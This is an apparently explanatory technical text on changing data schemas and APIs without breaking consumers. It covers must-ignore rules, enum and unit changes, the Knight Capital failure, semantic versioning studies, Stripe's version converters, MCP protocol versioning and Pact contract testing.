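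*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product search service with two consumers, each of which checks every reply against a full copy of the schema. A third asks for a description of each product. The existing consumers do not need the description, but they would reject any reply that contained it because their copies of the schema do not allow extra fields. They would also reject any reply that lacked the in-stock field, which neither of them uses and which takes considerable resources to produce.

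The usual remedy is the "must ignore" rule, under which a reader skips anything it doesn't recognise. The schema has to permit this, which in Robinson's XML example means reserving a place for extensions from the start. Robinson also suggests the simpler approach of having each consumer check only the fields it uses. The provider can then also drop the stock field, once it finds out that no consumer reads it.

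Ignoring a field is safe only if the rest of the message means the same without it. Suppose Orders used to subtract discounts from `total` and now sends the full price in `total` and the reduction in `discount`. An old version of Billing ignores `discount` and charges the full price. Robinson mentions that writers can guard against this by marking an element so that a reader that doesn't understand it must stop.

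*OpenAgenet* (2026), a network design that lets AI agents find and use one another's services, sets a similar rule. Software on an older version may ignore an unknown field if it is optional, but should reject or set aside the message if the field is required. The software also may not silently drop a field covered by a digital signature when it recomputes the signed content, because the result would no longer match what the sender signed.

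A new enum value can cause old readers more trouble than a new field. Suppose an order's `status` can be `OPEN` or `PAID`, and Orders adds `REFUNDED`. Billing can't ignore the change, because it uses `status` and its code doesn't handle `REFUNDED`. An Avro reader reports an error when it receives an enum value missing from its own schema, unless that schema sets a default for the enum. Avro had no such default before version 1.9.0, and the feature request that led to it, Apache Avro's *use default to allow old readers to specify default enum value*, pointed out that nobody could add a value and keep old readers working. Because the default belongs to the reader's schema, it has to be in place before the new value arrives.

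Protocol Buffers keeps the unfamiliar value and raises no error, so its guide classes the addition as safe for the message but warns that it can still break the program. Some code that lists every possible status will no longer compile against the new schema. Code that does compile may behave incorrectly. For example, if Billing sends a reminder about every order whose status is not `PAID`, customers will get reminders about purchases the shop has already refunded.

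### When the message decodes and the answer is wrong

R(s) contains the messages that a reader accepts, including any that it interprets differently from what the writer meant. A schema change can therefore satisfy all the rules above and still cause a reader to misinterpret messages.

The default in version 2 of the Orders schema shows how a default can cause harm. Suppose the shop had sold to some American customers, who paid in euros, before anyone added `region`. Their records are version 1 records, so a reader on version 2 fills in "EU". The change is fully compatible, the registry accepts it, and every record decodes, but Billing applies European tax to American orders. By choosing that default, the agent in effect claimed that every order already in storage was European, which was false. Since each reader takes the default from its own schema, another component could fill in "US" for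 the same record, and the two components would have different regions for an order that neither had changed.

A default that means "unknown" avoids the false claim. Avro allows a field to be either text or null, a marker for no value, with null as the default. The Protocol Buffers documentation similarly recommends that the first value in an enum, a fixed list of values, mean only that no value was specified. Consumers then need code to handle unknown values, which is more work than assuming "EU", but the agent who writes that code knows that the value may be unknown.

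Units cause the same trouble. When `total` changes from euros to cents, the sets of possible messages stay the same, so both inclusions hold. A check can detect a change of unit only if the schema records the unit in some form. Avro, for example, can store a decimal number as a whole number plus a scale, which gives the position of the decimal point. If an agent changes the scale from 2 to 3, an existing 12.34 is read as 1.234. Confluent's registry accepts this change under its ordinary rules because the stored type is the same. Its stricter policy, LOGICAL, rejects changes of scale and changes from a count of days to a count of milliseconds. An agent can force a change of scale past this policy, but changing it back also violates the policy and must be forced too.

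More thorough structural checks would not help with `total`, whose unit appears nowhere in the schema. *Shift schema drift left* (2026) presents a tool that compares schemas at compile time and checks the schema of the real data again just before storing the data. The tool catches mismatched structures earlier than a failed run would, but the paper explicitly does not claim that it checks meaning.

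### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after reusing an old identifier for a new purpose, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying the findings.

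Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. One feature of this program, Power Peg, ran when an order arrived with a certain flag set to "yes". Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

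In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it used the same flag. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

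A schema check would have found nothing wrong, since the flag had the same name, type and permitted values as before, and all eight servers could read every order. If Knight had created a new flag, the eighth server would not have started Power Peg and would probably have ignored the flag or rejected the orders. Knight had retired Power Peg, but the old flag still started it on any server with the old code. Protocol Buffers has a rule against reusing field numbers to prevent the same problem.

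Knight planned the upgrade in the right order, with the new code on the servers before the first new orders arrived. But the plan depended on every reader having upgraded, and Knight had no check to confirm that. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff did not generally read them.

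Knight's attempted repair made matters worse. While flagged orders were still coming in, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg too. The safe order for a rollback is the reverse of the safe order for an upgrade, so Knight needed to stop the flagged orders before removing the code that handled them.

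## API versioning and the retirement of old interfaces

If a provider keeps its old interface running beside a new one, each consumer can switch when it is ready. Suppose the Orders agent wants `total` in cents. Orders can offer version 1, where order 17 has a `total` of 40, and version 2, where the same order has a `total` of 4000. Billing keeps using version 1 until its agent has time to change it, and the shop doesn't need to know the accounting firm's schedule. But the Orders agent has to maintain both versions and find out when it can drop version 1, and the second task is usually harder.

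### What a version number promises

Most public collections of libraries encourage a convention called semantic versioning, or semver. Each release gets three numbers, major, minor and patch, and the number that goes up describes the kind of change. After release 2.3.1, the next release should be:

- 2.3.2 if it only fixes bugs
- 2.4.0 if it adds something backward compatible, such as a `discount` field
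- 3.0.0 if it contains a breaking change, such as the switch to cents

Releases whose major number is 0 promise nothing, because the library is still in early development.

A consumer can specify a range of versions it accepts, such as 2.3 or later but below 3, and a build tool picks a release within that range. A new minor release can therefore reach the consumer without any agent reading about it. This is safe only if providers number their releases correctly.

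Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser began to test this on Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, in *Semantic versioning versus breaking changes* (2014). *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository* (2017) extended the work and covers more than 22,000 libraries up to July 2011. A program compared each release with the one before it and listed changes that could stop an already compiled consumer from running, such as a deleted function. Minor releases contained such changes as often as major ones, and the researchers concluded that breaking changes were widespread whatever the version number.

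*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis on the 2011 collection and on a larger one that runs to 2018. The table gives the share of upgrades that contained at least one breaking change.

| Type of upgrade | Raemaekers and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9% | 72.7% | 61.8% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
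| Patch | 23.8% | 24.2% | 14.6% |
| Minor and patch combined | 29.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| Upgrades examined | 80,589 | 11,384 | 119,879 |

The figures in the two middle columns come from the same collection and differ because of the method. Ochoa and colleagues kept only libraries used outside the publishing group, which removed most of the files. They also excluded code in languages other than Java and code that developers had marked as unstable, and they replaced the comparison program, whose development had stopped in 2005, with a more accurate one. These changes doubled the figure for major upgrades but barely moved the combined figure for minor and patch upgrades. The original study was therefore about right on how often a supposedly safe release contains a breaking change, but it was wrong to conclude that the version number made no difference.

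The fall from 30.5% to 20.1% comes mainly from the later years. The share of minor and patch releases that contained a breaking change dropped from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Many of the early developers could not have been following semver, since its first edition appeared in 2009.

Ochoa and colleagues' best-known figure is that 83.4% of upgrades comply with semver. For a consumer deciding whether to accept a minor or patch release, the relevant figure is the 20.1%, because the 83.4% counts every major or early-development upgrade as compliant, whatever it contains.

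Even then, the consumer is often unaffected. Raemaekers and colleagues had estimated the damage by inserting each change separately into the old library, recompiling its consumers and counting the errors. Ochoa and colleagues suspected that this method exaggerated the effect, because deleting a function usually forces further edits inside the library itself. They instead searched 293,817 compiled consumers for uses of the changed parts and found that breaking changes affected 7.9% of these consumers.

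Neither team could detect a change that altered only behaviour, so the true rate of breaking releases is higher than the table suggests. The review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* includes a study of JavaScript packages that started from failures consumers had suffered. Of 64 breaking changes, 61 had arrived in releases that were not major, so the version number had almost never indicated the change that broke a consumer. Because the study started from failures, this 95% is not the share of minor releases that break something.

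A version number helps predict risk, since a patch release on Maven Central is about a quarter as likely as a major one to contain a breaking change. But an agent chooses the number from what it knows about its own change. If the Orders agent considers the switch to cents a bug fix, it will publish a patch release. Programs that check version numbers automatically would let the release through, because they compare only names and types, which the switch leaves unchanged. An agent that accepts an upgrade therefore still has to run its own tests.

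### Running several versions of a service

A consumer has its own copy of a library, so an old release keeps working for as long as the consumer keeps it. Orders is a service that runs on the shop's computers, so every consumer loses version 1 when the shop switches it off.

Each request to a service has to specify a version of the interface. Many services put the version in the address, as in `/v1/orders/17`. Others read it from a header, a labelled line sent with the request. Normally only the major version number appears, because consumers don't have to do anything about compatible changes.

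Lercher, Glock and colleagues (2023), in *Microservice API Evolution in Practice*, interviewed 17 developers, architects and managers at 11 companies about how they change microservice APIs. Thirteen ran several versions at once, typically between two and eight. Eight of them kept all the versions inside one program, which translated old requests for the current code. Five ran each version as a separate program, which keeps each program small but leaves several copies of the code to maintain.

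*APIs as infrastructure* (2017), by the payments company Stripe, gives a detailed design for the one-program approach. Stripe names versions by date. A customer's first request pins their account to the newest version until they upgrade. The customer can try another version on a single request by naming it in a header.

Stripe's code produces only the newest form of each response, and a chain of converters turns that into older forms. Suppose Orders worked this way and Billing made its first request in January. Orders then made two breaking changes, switching `total` to cents in March and renaming it `amount` in June.

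1. Orders builds the response in its current form, `{"id": 17, "amount": 4000, "currency": "EUR"}`.
2. It looks up Billing's account and finds the January version.
3. The June converter renames `amount` to `total`.
4. The March converter divides `total` by 100.
5. Billing receives `{"id": 17, "total": 40, "currency": "EUR"}`, as it always has.

Each converter undoes one change, and its author can assume that the data will arrive in the form it had when they wrote the converter. A new breaking change therefore needs only one new converter, however many old versions there are. By 2017, Stripe had used this design for almost a hundred breaking changes.

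A converter can't handle every change. If a new version handles payments differently, rewriting the response isn't enough, and Stripe's main code has to check which behaviour the customer expects. These checks accumulate and make the code slower and harder to read. A converter also can't put new data into a format that can't represent it. If Orders promised its January consumers prices in whole euros and then sells something for €40.50, dividing 4050 cents by 100 gives 40.5, which isn't a whole number.

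Stripe now makes breaking changes less often. According to *Versioning*, Stripe has limited them to two major releases a year since September 2024, with monthly versions that contain none. An old version can still change by accident when an engineer edits code that several versions share. In the newer part of its API, Stripe therefore shows reviewers how each proposed edit would affect past versions, which has helped it catch accidental changes.

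### Changing an interface without version numbers

GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a service, lets developers change an API without versioning it. The consumer lists every field it wants, so Billing would request `id` and `total` and receive nothing else. The Orders agent can therefore add fields without affecting existing consumers. To retire a field, the agent marks it as deprecated, meaning it still works but will be removed, and removes it once requests for it stop.

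In an ordinary web API, the provider can't see which fields a consumer uses, because it sends the whole record every time. *Why Doesn't Stripe Automatically Upgrade API Versions?*, by a Stripe engineer, gives this as the reason Stripe leaves upgrades to its customers. Stripe can tell that a customer requests payments, each of which used to include details of any dispute, but it can't tell whether the customer's code reads those details. In GraphQL, consumers name the fields they want, so the provider has a much better idea of which ones they use, although some consumers request fields that they never use.

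GraphQL doesn't help an agent change what an existing field means. If `total` switched to cents, every consumer that asked for it would get the wrong amount. The agent has to give the new meaning a new name, then move every consumer to that name. The usual method, called expand and contract or parallel change, works with any kind of API. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* traces it to a 2010 talk by Joshua Kerievsky. Hodgson (2023) describes it as expanding a system to support both schemas, then contracting it once every part supports the new one.

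For Orders, the steps would be as follows.

| Step | What the Orders agent must know | What the Billing agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Add `total_cents` and keep `total` | Whether any consumer rejects unfamiliar fields, and which code changes an order's price | Nothing, if Billing ignores unfamiliar fields |
| Move consumers to `total_cents` | Who the consumers are and how to reach them | That the field exists, that its unit is cents, and that every running copy of Orders returns it |
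| Confirm that nobody reads `total` | Which consumers still use it, including any that run only once a year | Whether any of Billing's own code still reads it |
| Remove `total` | That no consumer will go back to an older release | That older releases of Billing no longer work |

During the middle two steps, Orders returns `{"id": 17, "total": 40, "total_cents": 4000, "currency": "EUR"}`. Both the old and new versions of Billing can read this record, so the Billing agent can upgrade and then roll back if it finds a problem.

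Adding the field will break any consumer that rejects unfamiliar fields, as in Robinson's product search service. It also means `total_cents` must always be 100 times `total`. If Orders stores both numbers, an agent that later writes a discount feature may update only one. It is safer to store only the cents and calculate `total` from them for each response.

The Orders agent depends most on others when confirming that nothing still reads `total`. Its logs can show that Billing requested order 17, but not which fields Billing read. The Orders agent can ask the Billing agent, which may have forgotten a report that runs every January. It can also announce a short period in which Orders leaves out `total`, so that any code that still reads the field fails while it is easy to restore.

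Thoughtworks (2021), a software consultancy, saw few teams use expand and contract for APIs. It more often found complicated versioning schemes or breaking changes where adding a field and later removing the old one would have been enough. It noted that the method requires providers to know something about who their consumers are, and many don't.

### Lost announcements and consumers that stay behind

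Lercher and colleagues asked 17 interviewees how they tell other teams about a change, and none had a general method. Inside their companies, nine used e-mail, six an announcement channel and five informal conversations. Four published release notes, and one developer was "pretty sure that no customer is really looking at that". The researchers found their interviewees through former colleagues, so the interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how common it is.

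Announcements of interface changes failed at several points. Nine interviewees had trouble with code changes that altered an interface without the provider expecting it, so the provider announced nothing. Seven had no record of who their consumers were. Some providers passed on only the changes they considered relevant, and one developer's team had a failure because the provider "didn't know that it was important for us". Messages that went through team leads and company representatives could arrive altered or not at all. Ten of the 17 interviewees said that their system, or one that relied on it, had broken because the other side misjudged a change or failed to announce it.

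Changes in behaviour were especially likely to go unannounced. All 17 interviewees considered a deleted or renamed field a breaking change, but only five thought a change in behaviour, such as a different time zone, could be one. Some interviewees deliberately changed behaviour to avoid changing the structure. This keeps every consumer running, but a wrong value may go unnoticed, whereas a structural change would have caused an error that somebody would notice.

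A provider could put the warning in the response itself, where it would appear in the consumer's logs. Yasmin and colleagues, whom Lercher and colleagues cite, checked 1,368 web APIs and found three that did this.

Consumers often stay on an old version even after they hear about a new one. Twelve interviewees had consumers who lacked the time to switch or saw no reason to touch something that worked, and five admitted that they treated other people's APIs the same way. The provider then has to keep the old version running, test each change against it, and sometimes add new features to it. Lercher and colleagues call this consumer lock-in, because the consumers decide how long the provider has to support its past designs. Three interviewees had built a cleaner version to escape the clutter, but this risked leaving them with one more version to maintain.

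Stripe's policy is to accept the burden of supporting old interfaces. *How should Stripe deprecate APIs?*, a chapter from a book on engineering strategy, describes a rule that the chief executive must approve any change that forces customers to alter working code. The reasons are partly commercial. Stability helps lock customers in, because a customer who never has to rework its payment code has little occasion to consider a competitor.

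Providers avoid lock-in when they control the consumers or don't need to keep them happy. Eleven of the 17 interviewees broke interfaces that only their own company used, and nine of the 17 repaired the consumers themselves. If the shop owned Billing, the Orders agent could break the interface, repair Billing itself, and skip most of the steps in the table. Some interviewees relied on government services that shut down old versions on a fixed date or changed without notice, and one learned of a change "when the application crashed". The shop doesn't control the accounting firm but wants to keep its services. It can set a deadline, as five interviewees had done, but it might lose those services if the deadline is too short.

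### Versions in the Model Context Protocol

Many AI agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for offering and calling tools. A server offers tools, such as one that creates a code repository, and describes each tool's arguments in a schema. The client, which is part of the agent's harness, fetches the list of tools and passes it to the model. The server and the agent usually belong to different people or organizations.

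MCP names its versions after the date of the last incompatible change, and the current one is 2026-07-28. Earlier versions began each connection with a handshake in which the two sides agreed on a version. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the handshake among the major changes, and now every request states its own version. The exchange works like this:

1. The client sends a request marked with the version it prefers.
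2. If the server supports that version, it answers.
3. If not, it returns an error that lists the versions it does support.
4. The client picks one that it also supports and tries again, or reports to the user that there is none.

A client can also ask for the list in advance with a call named `server/discover`, which every server on the new version must support.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client or server that supports both the old and new styles works with counterparts that use either one. A client that supports only the new style fails with an old server, and not always cleanly, because the server may carry out an ambiguous request under the old rules. An old client can't switch to the new style, so the server's error message may be the only explanation its user gets.

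MCP also now has a formal policy for removing features. A deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months, or 90 days in exceptional cases, and appears in a public list. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that there was previously no such policy and that breaking changes could arrive without warning.

The protocol version covers only the format of messages, so a server can rename a tool's argument or change its default while the version stays at 2026-07-28. The client can detect the change by fetching the tool list again, and the new specification lets the server state how long a list stays fresh, for instance five minutes. To learn of changes sooner, the client has to subscribe to notices (*MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026). Neither mechanism keeps the old tool available beside the new one. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*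 (2026) recommends that servers do this voluntarily, by raising their own major version and supporting old schemas for a while. It also suggests announcing that version in the handshake, but the handshake no longer exists.

A fresh tool list is more useful to an AI agent than to an ordinary program, because the model can read a renamed argument in the new schema and use it without anyone rewriting code. The greater danger is a call that still works but does something different. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case in GitHub's MCP server, where a request that gives only a repository name creates a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. An agent that relied on the private default would publish its code if the operator went back to 1.3.0. Setting `private: true` in the call makes the repository private in both versions.

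GitHub's change was visible in the tool's description, but some changes are not. The same paper reports that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, altered data in a mode that should have been read-only. Version 0.22.6 rejects the same call, but the schema is identical in both versions, so a client could not detect the change by fetching the tool list again.

An update can also give a tool more power without breaking any old call. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared 228 pairs of successive MCP server releases and found new arguments whose names suggested wider access in 20 of them, although two packages accounted for most of these cases. One of the two, a server for controlling mobile devices, added arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The compatibility rules for calls treat this as a safe upgrade because the server still accepts everything it accepted before. But a user who approved the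 earlier tools had not agreed to let an agent pass them file paths.

The public registry of MCP servers doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so nobody can find such changes there. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined what the registry does record. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host without any way to inform the clients already using them. The paper proposes that the registry store each version of a tool's definition and publish the differences in a form clients can check. Clients could then warn users about GitHub's new default and the added file paths, but they would still miss the change in DBHub.

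## Consumer-driven contract testing

Before the Orders agent can remove `total`, it has to find out which consumers still read it. In consumer-driven contract testing, each consumer writes down what it needs in a form a program can check, and the provider runs these checks before releasing a change.

### Provider contracts and consumer contracts

Robinson described the idea in 2006 using the example of a product search service. Its two consumer applications would reject any reply without the `InStock` field, although neither used it. The provider's team had to ask the owners of both applications to find out that nobody needed the field.

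In Robinson's solution, each consumer checks only the fields it uses. A marketing application uses `CatalogueID`, `Name`, `Price` and `Manufacturer`. A reseller's website uses all of these except `Manufacturer`. Both give their checks to the provider, which runs them on its own output. No check covers the `InStock` field, so the provider can drop it. If the provider tried to drop `Manufacturer`, only the marketing application's check would fail, and the provider's team would know whom to talk to.

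Robinson distinguishes three kinds of contract.

| | Provider contract | Consumer contract | Consumer-driven contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Everything the provider offers | What one consumer expects | What all current consumers expect, combined |
| In the example | Five fields | Four fields for marketing, three for the reseller | Four fields |
| Coverage | Closed and complete | Open and incomplete | Closed and complete |
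| Number | One | One per consumer | One |
| Authority | Authoritative | Not authoritative | Not authoritative |
| Valid for | A limited time or place | A limited time or place | A particular set of consumer contracts |

A consumer contract is open and incomplete because other consumers may rely on things it leaves out. The consumer-driven contract is complete, but only for current consumers. It has no authority of its own because it follows from their demands, and it changes when a consumer joins, leaves or stops using a field.

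Besides fields, Robinson says a contract can include the operations a consumer can call, security rules, speed, and the course of a longer exchange. For example, a customer who reserves a hotel room and returns to pay the deposit expects the service to remember the reservation.

Consumers still depend on the provider just as much, and Robinson acknowledges that "a breaking change is still a breaking change". But the provider can now see which consumer a change would break and offer that consumer a reason to stop using the old field. Robinson did not prescribe a tool, and thought a spreadsheet and some e-mails could be enough for a small group.

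### How Pact checks a contract

The best-known tool for consumer-driven contract testing is Pact, which developers at the property website realestate.com.au first wrote in 2013. One reason to use it, according to *Pact Testing*, a guide for developers of the British government's website, is that a team might otherwise remove a field without knowing that a consumer needs it.

A Pact contract is a list of interactions, each with a request and the smallest response that the consumer can work with. Billing's contract for Orders might have this one:

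- **Starting state:** an order of 40 euros exists, with number 17
- **Request:** `GET /orders/17`
- **Expected response:** status 200 (success), with `{"id": 17, "total": 40}`

The response leaves out `currency` because Billing doesn't use it. Pact tests the two sides separately:

1. The Billing agent writes a test that contains this interaction. Pact starts a mock provider in place of Orders.
2. The test runs Billing's real code, which sends a request to the mock. If the request matches the contract, the mock returns the expected response.
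3. The test checks that Billing handles the response correctly, in this case by producing an invoice for 40 euros.
4. Pact writes the interactions to a file, and Billing's build (the automatic process that compiles and tests it) publishes the file to a broker, a server that stores contracts and test results.
5. The Orders build fetches the file. Code on the Orders side creates the order of 40 euros, and Pact sends the recorded request to the real Orders.
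6. Pact compares the real response with the expected one and sends the result to the broker.

Billing and Orders never have to run at the same time. The mock is a stub like the one in Billing's earlier tests, which kept returning 40 after Orders had switched to cents. But Pact also replays the stub's contents against the real Orders, so an outdated stub can cause a visible failure.

Each interaction runs by itself, with its own starting state. According to Pact's *Provider states*, the setup code puts the data straight into the provider's storage. Billing can therefore add a second interaction that makes the same request when order 17 doesn't exist, and check that it handles the error.

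Pact is strict about requests and lenient about responses. The mock provider rejects a request body with an unexpected field, but the real provider may return extra fields. As Pact's *Gotchas* explains, a consumer can't require that a field be absent, because another consumer may need it.

### Which versions can run together

The broker combines the contracts and results into a table that Pact calls the matrix. Pact's *Can I Deploy* gives this example, with a consumer named Foo and a provider named Bar.

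| Foo version | Bar version | Did Bar satisfy Foo's contract? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 56 | Yes |
| 23 | 56 | Yes |
| 23 | 57 | No |
| 23 | 58 | Yes |
| 24 | 58 | Yes |
| 25 | 58 | No |

Foo 22 or 23 can run with Bar 56, while Foo 24 needs Bar 58. No version of Bar satisfies Foo 25, and Bar 57 doesn't satisfy any version of Foo.

Suppose Foo 22 and Bar 56 are running, and the teams want to move to Foo 24 and Bar 58. Neither team can make the whole move first, because the table has no success for Foo 24 with Bar 56 or for Foo 22 with Bar 58. They can get there through Foo 23, which works with both versions of Bar:

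1. Upgrade Foo from 22 to 23.
2. Upgrade Bar from 56 to 58, skipping 57.
3. Upgrade Foo from 23 to 24.

Before a release, an agent runs the command `can-i-deploy` with the component's name, version and target environment, such as production. The broker looks up what is already running there, checks the table, and returns yes only if it has a successful result for every pair. In the documentation's example, an agent asks about Foo 24 while Bar 56 is in production, and the answer is no because the table has no row for that pair. After a release, the agent runs `record-deployment` to update the broker's record of what is running.

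The broker's answer can go out of date. Pact's *6. Platinum* describes a provider that passes its checks on Monday and goes live on Friday, by which time somebody may have released a different version of the consumer. So the agent should ask again just before the release. For phone apps, the provider has to satisfy every old version that people still have installed. The broker also relies on what the release script records. If a script recorded a release as finished while one of eight servers still had the old code, as happened at Knight Capital, the broker's answer would be wrong for that server.

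The broker attaches each result to the content of the contract, not to the consumer's version number. A new version of Foo with the same contract as Foo 24 could therefore run with Bar 58 without another test. Pact recommends keeping random data out of contracts because a random value makes an unchanged contract look new.

### When a consumer asks for something new

If the Billing agent publishes a contract that expects a `discount` field before Orders provides one, the next Orders build will fail. The failure blocks the release of even an unrelated fix, although Orders still works with the version of Billing in production.

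Pact avoids this with a feature called pending pacts. A contract is pending until the provider first satisfies it. While it is pending, the broker records any failure, but the Orders build continues. The new version of Billing can't be deployed, because `can-i-deploy` finds no successful result for it. Once Orders adds `discount` and passes, the contract is no longer pending. Any later failure blocks the Orders build, since only a change to Orders can have caused it.

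The broker tracks this separately for each of the provider's branches. If an Orders agent adds `discount` on an experimental branch, the main branch can still release without it.

Pact treats the first successful verification as the provider's implicit acceptance of the contract, so a provider can commit to behavior by accident. In the earlier example, Billing relied on Orders listing the newest purchase first, although Orders had never guaranteed this. A contract that expected this order would pass at once, without anyone on the Orders side deciding to guarantee it. The contract would still be an improvement, because moving Orders to a database that returns purchases in a different order would now cause a failed build instead of reminders about old purchases.

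### Catching the switch from euros to cents

Billing's contract doesn't yet specify how closely the real response must match the example. It could check only the type. According to Pact's *Matching*, the mock then returns the example value to the consumer, but the provider passes if it returns any value of the same type. Like the schema, this contract would miss the switch to cents, because 40 and 4000 are both numbers.

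The other option is for the contract to require exactly 40. The Orders build creates an order of 40 euros, gets 4000 in the response, and fails. This works only if the contract also fixes the starting state. If the state were just "an order exists", the Orders agent could choose any stored price that made the response 40.

Pact generally advises matching responses loosely so that harmless changes don't break the build. But its *Writing Consumer tests* recommends deciding field by field and using exact values where the contents matter. An amount of money is a good candidate for an exact value. Billing needs only one exact example to establish the unit, and can check types everywhere else.

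Even the exact check can miss an error, because the Orders agent writes the setup code that creates the order. Suppose this code writes the number 40 directly to the database, and the agent then changes the database to store cents. Unless someone updates the setup code, it now creates an order of 40 cents. Orders returns 40 and the check passes, but every real invoice is a hundred times too high. The setup code has to store 4000 for the check to test what Billing intended.

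A type check is enough if the Orders agent uses expand and contract, adding `total_cents` and later removing `total`, because the removal breaks every contract that includes `total`, whatever value it expects. Pact's *FAQ* suggests deleting an old field in a private copy of the provider and running all the contracts to find out whether anyone still reads the field. This will reveal Billing's forgotten January report only if somebody included it in the contract.

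### Contracts that start from the provider

A provider can also write the contract. In provider-first testing, the Orders agent publishes a description of the interface and tests Orders against it, and consumers build their code to fit. The agent doesn't need to know who the consumers are, so this suits public services, but the agent doesn't learn which fields consumers use. Ministry of Testing's *Verifying Relationships* also points out that the same team defines both the contract and the test, and that the test is useless once the team stops maintaining it.

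Generating Billing's contract from the Orders description would not help. Pact's *FAQ* compares this to "marking your own exam", because it does not test whether Billing's code fits the contract.

In bi-directional testing, the provider publishes a description of its interface, the consumer publishes a contract, and a program compares the two. SmartBear sells this as part of PactFlow, a commercial version of Pact's broker. According to SmartBear's *Consumer Testing Guide*, consumers can convert mocks from their existing tests into a contract and don't have to reduce the mocks to a minimal set. This saves a lot of work, but Pact no longer replays the consumer's requests against the real provider.

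| Method | Who writes the expectations | What a program checks | Does it catch the switch to cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-first | The provider | The provider's code against its own description | Only if the provider's tests still expect euros |
| Consumer-driven | Each consumer | Each side's code against the consumer's examples | Yes, with a fixed starting state and an exact value |
| Bi-directional | Both sides | Each side's code in its own tests, then one document against the other | Not if the description gives only the type |

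### How much the examples cover

Schwarz, Quast and Riehle (2025) give the most detailed evaluation in *Ensuring Syntactic Interoperability Using Consumer-Driven Contract Testing*. They spent three months adding Pact to a university project with four services and a user interface, then planted 53 defects at the interfaces. They report that contract tests caught 41 of these, or 77%, but that count includes five defects that would have required tests the project didn't have. The tests they had written caught 36, or 68%.

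Of the 12 defects that contract tests could not catch, 11 changed the range of values that a field or parameter could take. Contract tests can miss these changes because a contract contains examples, and each example tests one value. If Orders adds the status `REFUNDED`, Billing's contract will keep passing as long as its examples contain only `OPEN` and `PAID`.

Writing the tests also uncovered four mismatches that were already in the project rather than planted for the study. Two concerned value ranges, and two concerned whether a field was optional. This suggests that thinking through an example can reveal a difference that running it would miss.

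More examples cover more cases, but someone has to choose the examples. Teams easily overlook unsuccessful outcomes, such as a search with no results or a failed login, according to the software news site InfoQ (2019). Schwarz and colleagues wrote at least one interaction for each status code, plus examples with and without optional fields.

Those last two are necessary because Pact deliberately doesn't let a contract mark a field as optional. If Billing's contract could make `name` optional, the contract would always pass, even if Orders sent `firstname` instead.

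Requests that change data need similar care. Suppose a consumer sends `lastname` to a provider that stores `surname`. Many providers will ignore the unfamiliar field and report success. Pact's guide to consumer tests recommends that the response include the saved record, so that the test can reveal that the name wasn't saved.

An agent can also write too many examples. In Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests*, a consumer of a user service adds separate examples for a blank username, one of 21 characters and one containing numbers. The provider then raises its limit from 20 characters to 50. This harms no consumer, but the contract fails and blocks the release. A single example of an invalid username, accepting any error text, would show that the consumer can handle a rejection without tying the provider to particular rules. How strict to be is a matter of judgement, and the exact `total`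 shows that some strictness is worthwhile.

### Who has to take part

Robinson limited the pattern to a single organisation or a closed community, where the provider has some influence over its consumers. Pact's documentation also advises against it when there are too many consumers for the teams to stay in contact. The provider of a public service with thousands of unknown users can't collect all their contracts, and `can-i-deploy` will report a change as safe to deploy even if it breaks a consumer the broker has no record of.

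Contracts are more promising for the shop and the accounting firm. The firm can keep its code private and still publish a contract listing the fields Billing reads, which the shop didn't know when it tidied up Orders.

Consumers may also ask for too much. InfoQ describes consumer-driven contracts becoming consumer-dictated, and Robinson worried that unreasonable demands could spoil a provider's design. InfoQ and Pact's maintainers both recommend that the teams talk before anyone publishes a contract. Pending pacts give the provider some protection in the meantime by letting it leave new demands unmet.

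Consumer teams do most of the work, although much of the benefit goes to the provider. Two of the three developers Schwarz and colleagues interviewed thought that contract tests took more effort than tests of a single function but less than tests of a whole service. The third thought they took the most effort of all. In a separate summary of the research, Schwarz mentions a later attempt to use contract testing at a company, which failed because the other teams would not commit to writing the tests.

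Recording the contract automatically might reduce the work. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) proposes recording the calls and values that pass between a program and a library while the program's own tests run. The proposal's only evaluation so far is an exploratory case study. A recording also includes whatever happened during the tests, so someone may still have to identify which parts the consumer needs.

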